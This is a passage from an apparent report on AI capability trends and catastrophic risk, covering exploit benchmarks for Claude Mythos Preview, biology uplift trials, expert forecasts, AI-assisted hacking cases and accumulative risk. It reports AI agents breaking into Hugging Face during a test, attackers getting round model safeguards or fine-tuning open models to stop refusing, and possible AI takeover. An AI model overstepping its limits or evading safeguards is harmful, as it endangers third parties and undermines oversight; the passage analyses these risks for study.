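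*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin et al., 2026) estimates how good a model can get with a given amount of computation for pretraining, the initial stage in which it learns to predict text. For each of six tests, it uses results from thousands of open models to draw a curve that 98% of scores should fall below. On four tests, the curve drawn from older models still fitted the next generation well, with 96% to 100% of new scores below it. On competition mathematics, the curve kept moving up because developers got more ability from the same computation.

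Laws in California and the EU use computation as a stand-in for ability, but models just below a fixed threshold will keep getting better at mathematics, and perhaps at other skills that improve in the same way. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a new training recipe could raise the ability attainable with a given amount of computation. Forecasts based on existing recipes would not account for this until the new models appeared.

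### Gains after pretraining

In Zhang and colleagues' data, models that have only been pretrained already score close to the best attainable on a test of broad knowledge, but well below the best attainable on mathematics and following instructions. Most of the remaining gain comes from what developers do after pretraining.

Developers use reinforcement learning to train models on problems with checkable answers, which makes the choices that led to success more likely. This teaches the model to use knowledge it already has, for instance by trying a second approach when the first fails. Tools let an agent test its code instead of guessing whether it works. Reasoning for longer also lets the model break a problem into steps and check them.

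Some models benefit much more than others from extra time. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could turn known flaws in real software into working attacks. In one experiment, the agents had up to six hours per flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, was still succeeding on new flaws well after two hours, with no clear sign of levelling off, so a half-hour test would have missed much of the difference between the two models.

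A technique can also be useless until models are good enough for it. Wei and colleagues reported that asking a model to reason step by step improved its answers only if the model had been trained with more than roughly $10^{23}$ operations. Once a technique works, people can apply it to models that are already in use, as they did with the memory adapter for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. So a model's abilities can grow after its release even though its weights stay the same. If those weights are open, the developer can't then withdraw the model.

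Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. If AI makes research 1.5 times as fast, an advance that forecasters expected in 12 months would arrive in eight. If each generation speeds up work on the next by a larger factor, forecasts based on past trends will predict advances too late, by a growing margin.

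Amodei can see data inside Anthropic that outsiders can't, so the claim is worth taking seriously but hard to verify. Faster coding doesn't speed up everything, since researchers still have to wait for training runs and experiments. He doesn't give a measurement of the speed-up in his essay, so it is unclear how much of the recent progress comes from AI doing research and how much from larger models and more computation.

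### FrontierMath

FrontierMath Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest tier, is the clearest recent case of fast progress on a hard test. When it came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that in October 2025, GPT-5 Pro solved 13% in one run and 17% over two runs combined. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%.

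OpenAI funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of its 48 problems and their solutions. This access alone can't explain the score, because a model that solved only those 28 would have scored 58%.

The result surprised people who had bet on it. In a copy of Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* from before September, traders gave only a 4% chance to a score of 90% or more by the end of 2026, and thought a score between 60% and 80% was most likely. This was a small market that used play money, and events with a 4% chance do sometimes happen. But the traders guessed too low, as one would expect if people were underestimating the speed of progress.

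The jump in scores may still have come from steady improvement. A percentage can't rise above 100, so steady improvement looks slow at first, fast in the middle and slow again at the end. Converting a score $s$ to log-odds, $\log\frac{s}{1-s}$, removes this effect. On that scale, a constant rate of improvement from 5% to 97.6% over 14 months would put the best score at about 18% in October 2025, close to what GPT-5 Pro achieved. The score would then have climbed from 20% to 80% in roughly six months. Three data points can't establish a trend, but these are consistent with steady progress on the log-odds scale, which would have been enough to surprise nearly everyone in that market.

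### Claude Mythos Preview

The ability to exploit software flaws seems to have improved more suddenly. Wang and colleagues tested seven models on 898 flaws, allowing two hours per flaw. They first switched off standard defences, such as loading a program at unpredictable locations in memory, then repeated the successful attacks with the defences on.

| Model | Flaws exploited, defences off | Still exploited, defences on |
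|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 |

Mythos Preview exploited more than ten times as many flaws as Opus 4.6, but the underlying improvement may have been modest. If every attack took 20 equally difficult steps, raising the accuracy of each step from about 0.81 to 0.92 would account for the whole difference. Nobody has measured those steps, so this is only a possible explanation.

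The counts also depend on more than skill. The newer Opus 4.7 did worse than Opus 4.6, often because it stopped early after concluding that a flaw couldn't be exploited. GPT-5.4 refused 36 of the tasks. A success counted only if the agent used the flaw it had been given, and by that measure Mythos Preview led GPT-5.5 by 37, with 157 successes to 120. If break-ins through other flaws are included, the lead shrinks to 16, with 226 successes to 210.

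Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

The index mostly measures how well models exploit a flaw they already know about. Epoch AI was much less sure how far Mythos Preview had advanced the practical work of finding flaws. At 21 major organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded rose to 142% above the 2025 average in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much money. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already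 searched its code with other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in the code and raised four false alarms. Its main advantages in finding flaws may be that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious, which saves human experts a lot of checking.

### Whether seven months is a discontinuity

Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos was not a break in the trend after accounting for its larger size and the time since earlier models. He adds that being able to increase size again was effectively a break in itself, and that hacking had crossed a threshold where it became "quite scary". Philip Fox also describes a dangerous threshold effect in *5 Takes on Mythos*. Britain's AI Security Institute calls the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

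These views fit together fairly well. A lead in months is the distance above the trend line divided by the line's slope:

$$\text{lead in months}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{trend}}{\text{gain per month}}$$

When a trend is fast, a large leap can look small if it is measured in months. AI hacking was already improving quickly, so seven months represents a large gain in ability. In a slow-moving field, the same gain would count as a lead of several years.

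On balance, Mythos Preview is better described as fast progress than as a discontinuity. The lower end of the interval is only three months, GPT-5.5 was also ahead of the trend, and earlier models could already do some of the same things. Since two companies beat the trend in the same spring, the trend itself may have been getting steeper. By September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a related test. Because models may have seen old flaws during training, OpenAI also built new tests, including one based on flaws dating from June 2026 onwards.

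An ability arriving seven months early matters more when people need longer to prepare. Suppose a hospital needs a year to replace an old software system, and starts a year before it expects AI to be able to break into it. If the ability arrives seven months early, the hospital is exposed for seven months. A company that can install a repair within a week is exposed for much less time. Anthropic gave defenders some extra time by restricting Mythos Preview to selected organisations, but this works only while attackers can't get an equally capable model elsewhere.

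### Testing before release

The dispute about Mythos Preview also shows how a test before release can miss a large gain. According to Epoch AI, some people thought the model was no better than GPT-5.5 because they had seen results from an early version much weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners. Others relied on benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum. The gap became clear only when harder tests appeared. A developer could miss a dangerous ability in the same ways, by testing a half-trained model or by using a test too easy to distinguish a good hacker from an excellent one.

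A test also needs enough time, money and tools. Wang and colleagues gave each agent one attempt per flaw and say more attempts or resources might raise the success rate. The best single model exploited 157 flaws in two hours, while all the models together exploited 239 across all the experiments, some of which ran longer. An attacker with a large budget could also try several models and use whichever works.

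Developers can allow for some of this with a safety margin, for example by strengthening safeguards when the trend suggests that a dangerous ability is still a year away. If the ability arrived seven months ahead of the trend, they would still have five months to spare. If it arrived 13 months ahead, the upper end of Epoch AI's interval, it would come before the safeguards. Early arrival is a particular problem for any judgement that a model is safe mainly because its abilities are limited.

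Some harm can also happen before a developer decides whether to release a model. *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) explains that the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking the ExploitGym test, and that one of the models they ran on had not yet been released.

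## How models could spread dangerous skills in biology and hacking

No human attacker directed the agents that broke into Hugging Face. A model can also be dangerous when someone who wants to do harm uses it to gain a skill they lack. Uplift is how much a model raises that person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with other available help such as search engines, textbooks and videos. A model gives little uplift if it only repeats information the person could easily find in a library.

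### Why a small gain in skill can matter

The expected number of successful attacks in a year is roughly

$$A=N\times m\times s$$

where $N$ is the number of people with access to a model, $m$ is the share of them who attempt an attack that year, and $s$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds. As an invented example, say a billion people use a model, one in ten million of them attempts mass murder in a given year, and each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. A hundred people try each year, and one succeeds about once a decade. If the model raises the chance to 1 in 100, one succeeds about every year. The model still fails 99% of the people who misuse it this way, and a trial with 50 volunteers would more likely than not record no successes at all.

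Now suppose the developer gives the same model to only 10,000 vetted scientists, who are no more inclined to murder than anyone else. The expected rate falls to one success in 100,000 years, which is the basic argument for restricting access to the most capable models. The starting chance also matters, because a model that raised a one-in-a-billion chance of success tenfold would hardly change the risk.

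The total stays low mostly because only a small share of people try. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, an article from early 2026, notes that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet the deadliest biological attack in modern US history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history. With so few cases, it's hard to tell whether lack of knowledge is what stops people. If other things mostly stop them, uplift matters less than the formula suggests.

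In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) put estimates into a longer version of this formula. He considered only individuals and very small groups who engineer a virus to start an epidemic, excluding states and non-contagious weapons such as anthrax. In his main scenario, AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helps attackers with planning.

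| Righetti's estimate | Today's baseline | With such an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biologists with doctorates who could make the virus | 20% | 40% |
| Science and engineering graduates who could | 1% | 11% |
| Other people who could | 0.1% | 1% |
| Chance per year of an epidemic from such an attack | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| Deaths if an epidemic takes off | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

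The figures are medians from a simulation, so they don't multiply out exactly. The number of capable people rises about elevenfold, but the chance of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold, partly because Righetti assumes the newly capable graduates are much less likely to try than the biologists. The six experts and five superforecasters (people with an excellent forecasting record) who reviewed his work gave somewhat lower probabilities of 0.1% and 0.6%. All of these estimates assume no new safeguards.

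### Knowing and doing

In the spring of 2025, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and its partners released the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about fixing problems in laboratory work. According to a *Time* report that Noah Smith quotes in *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 37.6%.

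SecureBio had designed the test to measure tacit knowledge, which people normally gain through years of lab work, so the results shocked its own researchers. One of them, Jasper Götting, later suggested to the publication Transformer that we may call this knowledge tacit only because people, unlike LLMs, can't hold so many scattered details in mind without long experience to connect them.

But a troubleshooting test covers only part of what an attacker would need. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives results for a newer model, notes that the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material and measures practical knowledge, not the ability to carry out a harmful project from start to finish. Someone who can answer a question about a contaminated sample may also still be unable to keep their own samples clean.

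Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps novices with practical laboratory work. They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Staff taught them safety but no biology. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet but no AI. The other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that detect and block dangerous exchanges.

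The three core tasks were to keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, and produce a harmless virus of the kind researchers use in gene therapy. Together they resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

| Share of participants who succeeded | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |
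| Growing cells, among people who attended nearly every session | 62.5% | 79.7% |

The difference in the first row is a single person. The difference in the second row fell just short of statistical significance, and the one in the third was significant. The LLM group also succeeded in growing their cells about six days sooner, and a larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. After the trial, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

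"No significant difference" is weak evidence here, because so few people succeeded in either group. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they got, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Its 95% interval for the core tasks allows LLMs to make success anywhere from a quarter to 2.6 times as likely. The top of that range would mean a success rate of about 17%, a gain of roughly ten percentage points, which is the size of the gain in Righetti's scenario. (Righetti is also one of the trial's senior researchers.)

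The models gave good explanations of how to grow cells, but they often recommended the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Beginners usually couldn't spot these errors, though an expert might have. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because some techniques are easier to learn by watching. Participants who used the LLMs more didn't grow cells more successfully than those who used them less.

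### What the trial says about newer models

The strongest models in the trial are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate for later models. Some of the weaknesses they found have probably shrunk. Models have become much better at computer work such as choosing the right DNA sequence, but a better text model may help less with keeping cells free of contamination, which depends on manual skill.

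The internet group's result doesn't go out of date in the same way. About one beginner in 15 finished the core tasks without any AI, more than one might expect. But the laboratory supplied the materials, the researchers simplified some of the work, and nobody had to combine the steps into one project. An attacker would also have to get the equipment, avoid attention and make something far more dangerous than a gene-therapy virus.

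### Where the forecasters went wrong

In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked experts to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the 46 experts' median estimate for 2028 was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI could match the best team of virologists on the virology test. If these annual rates lasted a decade, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3% at the lower rate and 14% at the higher rate.

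Most of the experts didn't expect an AI to do that well on the test until after 2030. SecureBio and the institute found that o3 had already done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

Taken literally, the experts' answers implied that the risk had just risen fivefold, but forecasters don't seem to have reacted that way. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a later survey of 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists, taken after o3's result. Their median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the new definition also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The two groups were different, so the comparison is imperfect, but a high score on the virology test seems to have been more alarming before a model achieved it than afterwards.

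The same forecasters predicted the results of the laboratory trial, expecting 12% of the internet group and 27% of the LLM group to finish the core tasks. Virologists, who know the work best, were furthest off, predicting 30% and 40%. Superforecasters predicted 8% and 16%. When 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the results, their median estimate of the chance of a large outbreak fell to 0.2%.

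LLMs reached high test scores sooner than the experts expected, but the experts expected them to be useful to beginners too early. It is therefore hard to know how much to trust their prediction that a repeat of the trial would find 7% of the LLM group succeeding in 2026 and 11% in 2030. They also said that if a future trial found success rates of 25% with LLMs and 5% without, their median estimate of the chance of a large outbreak would rise to 0.7%.

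### Anthropic's judgement on Mythos 5.2

Developers have to make such judgements before every major release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the Claude 5.1 models describes two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It crosses the second, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. In September 2026 Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Claude Mythos 5.1 had crossed only the first.

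In November it reached the same conclusion about CB-2 for Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the evidence, which includes an exercise in which people used the model on a hard problem about bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria. Thirteen of the 16 participants said that without the model they couldn't have finished in the 16 hours allowed. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days. Their estimate for reproducing the work people did with Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days.

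But no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited research that was only loosely relevant and overstated the novelty of its small variations on existing work. Using it saved people a great deal of time, but the plans probably wouldn't have worked.

Mowshowitz agrees that the model fell short of CB-2, but asks what score would have counted as passing. He also doubts that the method would give advance warning if a future model suddenly overcame these weaknesses. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the Mythos 5.1 decision, also agrees with Anthropic's conclusion. It objects that the company may have relied on fewer than ten experts, only three of them for chemical weapons, and didn't disclose any check by an outside organisation. With so few graders, one or two people's opinions could change the result.

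At least one worrying case has also occurred outside the tests. In September 2026 Anthropic said that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. The company also said it had put stronger safeguards in its latest models, according to an Associated Press report carried by Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says It Blocked Misuse of Its AI* (2026). "Could support" is far from proof that anyone was building a weapon. But these users were scientists, and most of the experts who spoke to Transformer were more worried about trained people than about beginners. A disgruntled researcher already has the manual skills that the beginners in the trial lacked, and can tell when a model is wrong.

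### Smith's engineered viruses and Wilke's reply

The risks described so far mostly involve known pathogens. The Belfer Center considers lower barriers the most immediate risk, but thinks AI-assisted design of new pathogens could have the worst long-term consequences.

In *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, Noah Smith describes the scenario he fears most. A terrorist gets round the safeguards of a nearly state-of-the-art AI and has it design 100 viruses in simulation. Each is ten times as contagious as Covid, kills 90% of the people it infects, and spreads for a long time before causing symptoms. The AI then writes a program that breaks into every virology laboratory in the world, makes the viruses there and releases them. Smith thinks this could end civilisation and possibly humanity, though he says he is not a biologist and doesn't know whether it is possible.

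The scenario needs several things that don't exist yet, including a simulation that can predict how a new virus behaves in people without any experiments, and laboratories that run without staff who might notice. According to Transformer, this kind of work still involves too many complicated steps to automate fully.

Claus Wilke, who designs viruses and proteins by computer, wrote a scathing reply, which the blog post *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon* quotes. He accepts that somebody may eventually use an AI-designed agent to harm people, but he compares the likely scale to a bomb in a shopping mall, with perhaps a few thousand deaths at most. He is quite confident that an attack that kills millions is at least a few decades away.

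Wilke mainly argues that viruses face a trade-off between killing and spreading. Ordinary seasonal flu infects the upper airways, so it spreads easily. H5N1 bird flu infects the lower lungs, which makes it more severe but limits its spread. Nobody has done the basic science needed to combine the two, and Wilke sees no reason to think an AI could skip the long and expensive experiments.

Wilke adds that the deadliest pandemic would come from a virus that spreads widely but kills only a small share of the people it infects. A virus that infects half the world and kills 1% of those people causes about 40 million deaths, while one that infects only 100,000 people and kills half of them causes 50,000. He considers Covid close to the worst case because it was mild enough for many people to ignore and could spread without symptoms. He doubts that a designed virus could do more damage.

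Pathogens that spread easily tend to be less lethal, but there are exceptions. Smallpox spread easily and was very lethal, especially in populations without immunity. Transformer cites an estimate that it killed five to eight million Aztecs in 1519 and 1520. Richard Moulange, a biosecurity researcher, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that engineers often improve on nature and that we should expect them to do the same with pathogens. In 2025, scientists used an AI model to design the complete genomes of new bacteriophages and then built them. Many of them worked, and some outperformed existing bacteriophages. Scientific American notes that the model is open-source and that people have already adapted it for other tasks.

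That is real progress, but it doesn't answer Wilke's objection about experiments. Researchers can test many bacteriophages cheaply on bacteria in a dish, but these tests can't show how a virus would spread through a city. The design model was also a specialised biological tool, not an LLM like the one in ChatGPT, although Moulange expects AI agents to operate such tools for ordinary users within a few years.

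Wilke is convincing about extinction and the 100 superviruses. His argument does less to rule out a global catastrophe. His own worst case is Covid, which killed many millions of people, so someone who made a virus that bad would have caused such a catastrophe.

### Hacking by criminals and states

Hacking doesn't require a laboratory, so people have already used models to do real damage. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including some in healthcare and the emergency services. The criminal also used Claude to help decide how much money to demand, which was sometimes more than $500,000.

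Three months later Anthropic described an espionage campaign by a group it believed worked for the Chinese state. The group used Claude to target about 30 companies and government agencies and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made a few important decisions. Claude also made things up, including passwords that didn't work.

In February 2026, Amazon's security researchers reported that a Russian-speaking criminal with limited technical skill had used commercial AI tools to get into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries in about five weeks. The attacker exploited weak passwords and exposed settings rather than new flaws, and usually moved on when a target was well defended. This is the kind of uplift in the formula, because AI let one person do work that would once have taken a team.

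These are only the detected cases, and the reports come from companies that sell AI or security. Nobody seems to have a reliable total for the damage that AI-assisted hacking has caused. The FBI counted $16.6 billion in reported losses from all internet crime in 2024, most of it from fraud, but had no separate figure for AI. The usual example of an extremely costly cyberattack is NotPetya, which Russian military intelligence released in 2017, long before LLMs could help. The White House put the damage at about $10 billion. None of the three AI-assisted cases seems to have caused nearly that much damage.

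Most of them also involved models much weaker at hacking than Claude Mythos Preview, which in April 2026 was about seven months ahead of an already fast trend. The 2025 record is therefore a poor guide to what a criminal could do with a current model.

### Whether defenders gain as much

Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws first. This is the idea behind Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations before anyone else. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes how the company extended this approach in June by releasing one model in two forms. Everyone could use Fable 5, which passed risky requests to a weaker model, while a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers got Mythos 5 with some of the safeguards lifted.

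Anthropic has since widened access, because defenders as well as attackers routinely search code for flaws. Its September *System Card* says that Fable 5.1 lets every user look for flaws in source code, though it still blocks some other requests. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that organisations that do security or biomedical research can now apply for the less restricted version.

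A head start is especially useful if both sides rely on similar models. Suppose a model can find 80 of a program's 100 flaws. If the owner uses the model first and fixes all 80, an attacker who later gets the same model will find little. The shared blind spots that weaken AI checking would help the defender here, because the model would probably miss many of the remaining 20 flaws again when the attacker used it. The advantage disappears if the attacker has a better model.

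A defender also has to patch the flaws the model finds and get everyone to install the patches. Publishing a patch can show attackers where the flaw was, and models are already good at turning a known flaw into a working attack. If attackers need 30 days to build that attack, a hospital that installs the patch after 20 days is safe from it. If AI cuts the 30 days to one, the hospital is exposed for 19 days.

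Big technology companies, which can search their own code and update it within hours, will probably gain more from AI than they lose, but hospitals, small businesses and factories with old equipment may well lose more than they gain. Recorded flaws at major organisations rose steeply after Glasswing began, but knowing whether attackers or defenders are ahead would require knowing whether fewer attackers are getting in, which a count of flaws doesn't measure.

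### Why open weights change the problem

When a company runs a model on its own computers, it can watch for misuse, close accounts and add new safeguards. Anthropic found the extortionist and the spies this way. But these controls are far from perfect. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's biological classifiers didn't cover contractors' conversations for 11 months. Tight controls also get in the way of legitimate research. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% because so many were false alarms, while still barring virology and toxicology. A company can correct both kinds of mistake once it notices them.

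Developers who release a model's weights mostly can't prevent its misuse, because they can't recall the copies. Anyone can run the model without the developer seeing the conversations, and a user with modest technical skill can often train it to stop refusing harmful requests.

A developer can instead try to keep a model from learning a dangerous ability by removing the relevant texts from its training data. This is difficult for hacking, which relies heavily on general programming skill, because a model without that skill would be useless to many users.

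Removing dangerous knowledge may work better in biology, where it is easier to separate from other knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered texts relevant to biological weapons out of the training data of small models. The models still lacked this knowledge after much further training on such texts, and their general abilities hardly suffered. However, they could still use the information if it was supplied to them, as might happen when a model runs as an agent with a search engine. David Manheim, who runs a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, suggested to Transformer that developers leave the microbiology of infectious diseases out of training, and thought this would be worthwhile even though it would hinder some research.

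Open weights also undermine one of the measures that experts thought would help most. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the experts to imagine that AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Their median estimate of the chance of a large epidemic in 2028 rose to 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% when they also assumed that the best models had closed weights and protection against jailbreaks, and that companies selling synthetic DNA had to screen customers and orders. Publishing a model's weights undoes the safeguards on the model, but screening still works because it doesn't depend on which model the customer used. As of February 2026, American law didn't require this screening.

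### Which domain could reach global catastrophe

Of the two, only biology could plausibly lead to a global catastrophe. A contagious virus keeps spreading after the attack, so one success could be enough even if many other attempts fail. Righetti's median estimate is 2.5 million deaths if an epidemic takes off, with a 90% range of 100,000 to 10 million. The median meets this report's definition of a global catastrophe, though the low end of the range does not.

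Malicious software can spread by itself too, but people can disconnect infected computers and restore them from backups. Even when Amodei forecast a botnet across the entire internet, he gave the damage in dollars rather than deaths. Malicious software could kill millions of people only if it disabled essential services in many countries and engineers couldn't restore them for weeks or months. A large accident is much more likely, and NotPetya was costly enough to count as one.

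The evidence about likelihood is much better for hacking than for biology. Criminals and states already use models to break into computers, whereas estimates for an engineered epidemic depend on a few past attacks, one laboratory trial and a lot of expert judgement. At Righetti's estimate of 1% a year, the chance of at least one such epidemic would reach 50% after about 69 years. But his 90% range for that scenario runs from 0.15% to about 13% a year. The low end is the same as his median without the AI, and at the high end the chance would reach 50% in five years.

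## How small harms could add up to lasting loss

Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon University thinks that writers on existential risk have focused too much on single overwhelming disasters, such as an engineered epidemic. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024), she contrasts this decisive risk with accumulative risk, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a shock it would once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

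### A perfect storm in 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a scenario set in 2040. Personalised propaganda and fake videos have made sensible public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices, and governments watch almost everyone. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth.

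Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Years of disinformation have left people too distrustful of each other and the authorities to restore order. Governments are too busy with crises at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

The argument that small harms could add up to lasting loss comes from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect one another. A small disturbance can spread from one part to another, as when one failed power station overloads its neighbours. Feedback can then amplify the disturbance, and beyond some threshold the whole system may change abruptly. Kasirzadeh argues that accumulated harm makes such a change more likely because it weakens the system's ability to correct itself.

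Her scenario isn't the best test of that claim. A simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy society, so it is hard to tell how much the earlier decay adds to the damage.

A toy model shows the idea more clearly. The earlier formula for lasting loss assumed that society repairs damage at a constant rate $r$. Suppose instead that damage also makes repair harder. Let $D$ be the share of society's normal functioning that is missing, and let new harms remove a further $h$ each year. Then

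$$\frac{dD}{dt}=h-rD(1-D)$$

A healthy society repairs damage at the full rate, and a half-ruined one at half that rate. With $r$ at 20% a year, the model gives:

| New damage per year | Level at which damage settles | Extra shock that causes collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 89 points |
| 3% | 18% | 63 points |
| 4.5% | 34% | 32 points |
| 4.8% | 40% | 20 points |
| More than 5% | It never settles | None needed |

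If damage occurs at 3% a year, society recovers from a shock that destroys another 30 percentage points of its functioning, but at 4.8% the same shock leads to total collapse. This tipping point comes entirely from the assumption that damage makes repair harder. If repair stayed at the full 20% however bad things got, damage of 4.8% a year would level off at a total of 24%, and society would eventually recover from any shock short of total destruction.

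### Three related accounts

In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen make the more modest claim that such AI could be an existential risk factor. The philosopher Toby Ord uses this term for something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely or harder to deal with, without being one itself. A war between great powers is the usual example, because it could lead to the use of nuclear or biological weapons.

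Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that AI is already a risk factor. Competition over AI could increase tension between nuclear powers. Algorithms that spread falsehoods could make people less willing to accept vaccines in a pandemic or agree on climate policy. The paper came out shortly before ChatGPT, so it is mostly about social media and surveillance rather than LLMs.

How much an increase in risk from AI matters depends on the size of the original risk. If the yearly chance of nuclear war were 1 in 1,000 and AI raised it by a tenth, the added risk would be 1 in 10,000 a year. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen don't estimate such numbers, and they deliberately say little about how AI might reduce the same risks.

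Adam Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, takes a view closer to Kasirzadeh's. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) divides the argument into three claims: AI will cause several distinct harms, these will do much more damage together than they would separately, and the result will be an existential catastrophe. Bales supports the second claim by suggesting that some harms make society less able to deal with the others. Inequality could lead to unrest that weakens the state. Repeated emergencies could exhaust institutions, as Covid did to British hospitals at its peaks. Rich people could protect themselves and lose interest in fixing the problems, while disinformation could stop everyone else from agreeing on what the problems are.

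Bales then describes three ways this could end in lasting loss. A few people or countries might gain extreme power, or AI systems might gradually come to make most of the decisions that shape society. An AI might also carry out a takeover that a healthier society would have prevented.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could suffer a lasting loss without any collapse. Institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because institutions need them. The economy needs workers, who receive about 60% of American GDP. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and even a dictator needs police who will follow orders. If AI did all this work, institutions could neglect people with little consequence to themselves. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue and depend less on their citizens.

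Companies and governments hand work over to AI because competitors that do so get ahead, so the loss doesn't require any AI to seek power. The obvious remedies could backfire. For example, a government that supports people who have lost their jobs gains power over them just as it stops needing their taxes. The economy might grow throughout, which would make the loss harder to notice.

The accounts differ a good deal in how capable the AI has to be:

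| Account | How lasting loss happens | General ability required |
|---|---|---|
| Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen | AI worsens nuclear, biological and other known risks | None beyond the AI of 2022 |
| Kasirzadeh | A shock topples a weakened society | No AGI in principle, though AI does much of people's work in the 2040 scenario |
| Bales | Interacting harms lead to concentrated power, loss of control or takeover | At least human level on many tasks |
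| Kulveit and colleagues | Institutions stop needing people | Better or cheaper than people at almost all cognitive work |

Kulveit and colleagues give the best explanation of why the loss would be permanent, but their account depends on AI very close to AGI, or a patchwork of specialised agents that amounts to it. Weaker models could start the process. If LLMs did a third of all office work, workers would lose some bargaining power, but companies would still need people for the rest, and governments would still need those workers' taxes.

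### Skill loss

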